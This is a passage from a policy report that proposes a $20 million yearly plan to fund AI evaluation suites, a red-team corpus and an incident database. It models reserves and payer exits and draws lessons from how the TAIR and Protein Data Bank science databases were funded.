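| Red-team corpus | Yes | Yes, and it could help attackers | Partly, since labs know what works on their own models | Consortium |
| Incident database | Only by making it much less useful | No | Yes, for failures that never reach the press | Government and levy, with a legal duty to report |

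Companies hold valuable data for both the corpus and the incident database, but their incentives to share the two kinds are very different. Labs can swap jailbreaks without a law because each gets something back. A lab that reports its own accident gets little in return, so the law probably needs to require those reports.

Governments also have a direct interest in the incident database. McGregor lists central banks and intergovernmental organisations among the AI Incident Database's users.

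### A $20 million plan

The figures in this plan are illustrative. In it, $12 million a year goes to evaluations, $5 million to a red-team corpus and $3 million to an incident database.

The $12 million would maintain five suites of agent tasks at the estimated $1.12 million each and pay about 25 independent evaluators at $250,000 each. The $5 million could pay for 12 staff at the same rate, $250,000 of expert judging, and $1.75 million for secure storage and people who try new attacks. The $3 million is more than three times the estimated combined cost of a public database and a confidential reporting system, which leaves room for management, legal advice and growth. A cautious funder could instead start with $1 million and add more as reports arrive.

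The payers also contribute $5 million a year for four years to build a reserve of $20 million, which is one year's cost. That brings the total to $25 million a year.

| Millions of dollars a year | Consortium | Governments | Levy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Red-team corpus | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Incident database | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reserve | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **8** | **7** | **10** | **25** |

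The government money in the corpus buys access for public testers, who would otherwise depend on the labs to show them which attacks work. A committee without lab employees chooses the tests.

The levy will almost certainly start last. Until then the other payers provide $15 million, which covers the whole corpus, half of the evaluations and two-thirds of the incident database, and adds $2 million a year to the reserve. The managers should hire only for that smaller budget until the levy becomes law.

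### What happens when a payer leaves

Suppose the reserve is full and the levy ends, perhaps because a court annuls it or a new government repeals it. The plan's income falls by 40%, to $15 million a year. Spending stays at $20 million, so the reserve can cover the $5 million annual gap for four years. If a single payer had funded everything and left, the reserve would last one year.

The four-year figure depends on some generous assumptions.

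| What happens once the reserve is full | Yearly income | First-year gap | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The levy ends and the others keep paying $15 million | $15 million | $5 million | 4 years |
| The levy ends after all the payers have cut their contributions by a fifth | $12 million | $8 million | 2.5 years |
| The levy ends and costs then rise by 20% a year | $15 million | $5 million | About 2 years and 5 months |
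| The levy and the consortium both end | $7 million | $13 million | About 18 months |
| A single payer funded everything and leaves | None | $20 million | 1 year |

The second case is quite likely, because payers will want to stop paying into a full reserve. That is reasonable, since the plan needs only $20 million a year by then. But the agreement should require the remaining payers to return to the higher rate if one of them leaves. It should also let the managers use the reserve contributions for running costs and spend the reserve on any of the three resources. Otherwise the evaluators could lose their jobs while the corpus still had plenty of money.

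The fourth case exposes a bigger weakness. The consortium and the levy are legally separate payers, but AI developers fund both, supplying $18 million of the $25 million. If the industry shrank sharply, developers might leave the consortium and persuade lawmakers to drop the levy. Only $8 million of their money is voluntary, which protects the budget in ordinary years but much less in a crash.

Splitting the levy between two countries would make the plan less dependent on one legislature. If each raised $5 million and one repealed its law, the plan would still have $20 million a year and wouldn't need to draw on the reserve. The government share could also come from several countries. If seven each paid $1 million, losing one would reduce the plan's income by only 4%.

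A year's reserve is not excessive, because a year or more can pass between applying for a public grant and starting the work. The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), a partnership that maintains a shared archive of molecular structures and has long experience of applying for such grants, reported this delay in slides for its advisers (wwPDB, 2025).

### How TAIR replaced its only large funder

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) is a database about thale cress, a small plant that biologists study to learn how other plants work. Its editors read research papers and record what each gene does, much as the AI Incident Database's editors turn news reports into records.

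The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for nearly all of this, at one time giving $1.6 million a year, according to Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price*. In 2009 TAIR's staff learned that the NSF would cut the grant by 25% a year and stop paying in 2013.

*Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) describes how TAIR's last four staff members kept it running by founding a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, which began collecting subscriptions in January 2014. They had already tried asking companies for voluntary sponsorship, and they concluded that it always raises less than a compulsory fee and rewards free riders. This is a discouraging precedent for the AI Incident Database, which is looking for sponsors.

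Phoenix based each university's price on how much its researchers used the database, because some large universities hardly used it and some small ones used it heavily. Non-subscribers could read a few pages of recent data a month and download anything more than a year old for free. Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, a little over half of the old $1.6 million grant. About 98% of subscribing academic institutions renewed.

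*Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025 TAIR's subscribers included 220 academic and nonprofit institutions, ten consortia, five companies, one country and 517 individuals. No single university could close it by leaving. But TAIR survived with less capacity, and its editors were adding information more slowly than when the NSF grant was at its peak.

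TAIR survived because the NSF withdrew gradually, the remaining staff were willing to start a new organisation, and universities already had library budgets for subscriptions. It also helped that TAIR had edited gene data users couldn't easily get elsewhere. Even Araport, a new portal that the NSF and a British funder had paid for, took much of its edited gene data from TAIR, whose grant had just ended.

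An evaluation suite could copy this approach by selling access to its current tests and publishing the questions after retiring them. The approach would work badly for an incident database, because people need to hear about a danger before a year has passed.

TAIR is also unusual. Reiser and Berardini's paper cites a study of 326 biological databases listed in 1997, which found that 62.3% were dead 18 years later. The survivors tended to have long-term support from an institution or a government. Subscriptions can rescue a well-known database but are risky for a new one.

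### How the Protein Data Bank changed hands

The Protein Data Bank is a free archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. In 1998 its existing funders, the NSF, the Energy Department and two parts of the National Institutes of Health, awarded $10 million over five years to a partnership of Rutgers University, the University of California, San Diego, and NIST, according to SDSC's *Rutgers, UC San Diego, and NIST Win Grant* (1998). The archive therefore had to move from Brookhaven National Laboratory, its previous host.

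*Transition Plan* (Berman, Westbrook and colleagues, 1998) set out a 13-month handover of the Protein Data Bank from Brookhaven to the RCSB partnership. In the first month Brookhaven supplied its software, instructions and tape copies of its files. Brookhaven would finish processing the structures it had already received, while the partnership processed everything that arrived after 27 January 1999. Users would get two months' notice of any change. The partnership took full responsibility three months early, as SDSC's *RCSB Assumes Full Responsibility for Protein Data Bank July 1* (1999) announced.

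An overlap between the outgoing and incoming teams costs money because both are working at once, but it can prevent a backlog like the one at the US National Vulnerability Database, which changed contractors without one.

The Protein Data Bank's funding also grew with its collection. In 2004 the number of US agencies supporting it rose from four to eight, and a new agreement provided $30 million over five years, according to the National Science Foundation's *Protein Data Bank Opens New Era With Broader Support* (2004). That was three times as much per year as the 1998 award. Over roughly the same period, the collection grew from just over 10,000 structures to nearly 24,000.

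However, all eight agencies belonged to one government. Reliance on a single government is a common problem in biology. The Global Biodata Coalition, a group of research funders, has named 52 databases it considers essential. The coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* estimates that US federal money is the main or critical source of funding for 26 of them.

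The Protein Data Bank has some protection because its partners in Europe and Japan have their own funders. The partners' main grants end at different times between 2026 and 2030, so a single bad year is unlikely to close them all. But some partners are short of money. One applied for a US grant of $900,000 a year and got $542,000.

The partners also reported that almost no grants pay for repairing ageing software. Their advisers made this repair the top priority and urged the partners to work out what it would cost (wwPDB, 2025). The advisers feared that the repair might never happen without a specific sum to raise. Maintainers of AI resources could likewise ask for, say, $300,000 to replace a test suite's old software instead of making a general appeal for upkeep.

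### Clauses that keep a resource running

Many of the arrangements that protected these databases can be written into a contract. In the $20 million plan, each payer should commit for at least three years, and the commitments should end in different years. A government may be unable to promise money from future budgets, but it could pay its three-year share, $21 million, into a trust at the start. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require companies to pay in advance too.

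A payer that wants to leave should have to give notice. ARL's *SPEC Kit 345* reproduces a 2011 agreement between libraries that jointly store printed material. Members must stay for three years, then give 12 months' written notice and keep paying until the notice period ends. In the $20 million plan, if the payer that gives $10 million gave a year's notice, the full reserve would last six years from the notice, compared with four years after a sudden exit. If that payer instead reduced its contribution gradually, as the NSF did with TAIR, by $2.5 million a year, the reserve would last seven years.

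The contracts should be public. UC Davis' *Purchase Agreement* (2014) shows when the university's TAIR subscription began and ended, though parts of it are redacted. Users of an AI resource need at least those dates, the yearly sum, the notice period and the rules for increasing the budget. The CVE Program's users learned only a day beforehand how close it was to losing its contract.

Someone else should hold a complete copy of each resource. The Protein Data Bank partners' charter, wwPDB (2013), required every partner to distribute identical files. A new charter replaced it in 2021, but the rule is still a good model. Two organisations in different countries could each receive a full copy of an incident database every week. Each extra copy of a private test suite increases the risk of a leak, so one encrypted copy with a trusted host may be enough.

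The copy should include the software and the editors' instructions, and a successor should try to restart the resource from it once a year. The files are of little use if nobody knows how to run the tests or decide whether a new report is a duplicate.

The contract should also name that successor. The 2013 charter required other partners to take over a failed partner's special duties, but left them to agree on which of them would do it. A named successor could start sooner. It should be independent of the labs, unlike the body that took over the AI Safety Fund. A retainer of $50,000 a year would cost 0.25% of the plan's running budget and could pay for the annual restart test.

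Finally, the budget should rise with the workload. Each extra AI incident costs roughly $180 in editors' time if it brings three further reports, and testing one more model on an agent suite costs about $36,000. If developers released ten more models than expected, testing them on all five suites would add $1.8 million. The payers could agree to cover increases of up to 20% a year automatically and vote on anything larger. An outside auditor should check the counts, because managers who get more money for each incident have a reason to split one event into several.

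The agreement also has to specify who can spend the reserve and who refills it. Kalkar and colleagues want rules on refilling and insolvency before any money arrives. A serious accident at one lab shouldn't use up money meant for everyone. They point to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an independent review of a financial firm and make the firm pay for it. An AI regulator could use the same power, and the reserve could pay the investigators until the lab paid.

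### Signs of trouble in the first year

The managers can check most of these signs from contracts and work records.

| When to check | Sign of trouble | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | Payers have made announcements but signed few multi-year contracts | Hire only for money under contract |
| After 6 months | No legislature is considering a levy | Plan for $15 million a year and look for more governments |
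| After 6 months | The number of unprocessed incident reports has risen for three months in a row | Use the workload rule to hire editors |
| After 12 months | The reserve holds less than $2 million | Stop starting new tests until it recovers |
| After 12 months | The successor can't restart a resource from its copy | Repair the copy and instructions, then try again |
| After 12 months | Companies have reported only incidents that were already in the news | Ask lawmakers for a reporting duty with limited legal protection |
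| After 12 months | Managers have spent upkeep money on new tests | Give upkeep its own budget that they can't move |

One bad result may have a harmless cause, such as a burst of AI news that creates a temporary backlog. But if contracts are unsigned and the reserve is empty, the plan still depends on goodwill, whatever the payers have announced.

Improper influence is harder to detect. A committee might retire a test because it has become too easy for models, or because a large payer scored badly. The committee should publish its reason and the latest scores each time. If it keeps retiring tests soon after the same lab does badly on them, the other payers should investigate before they renew their funding.
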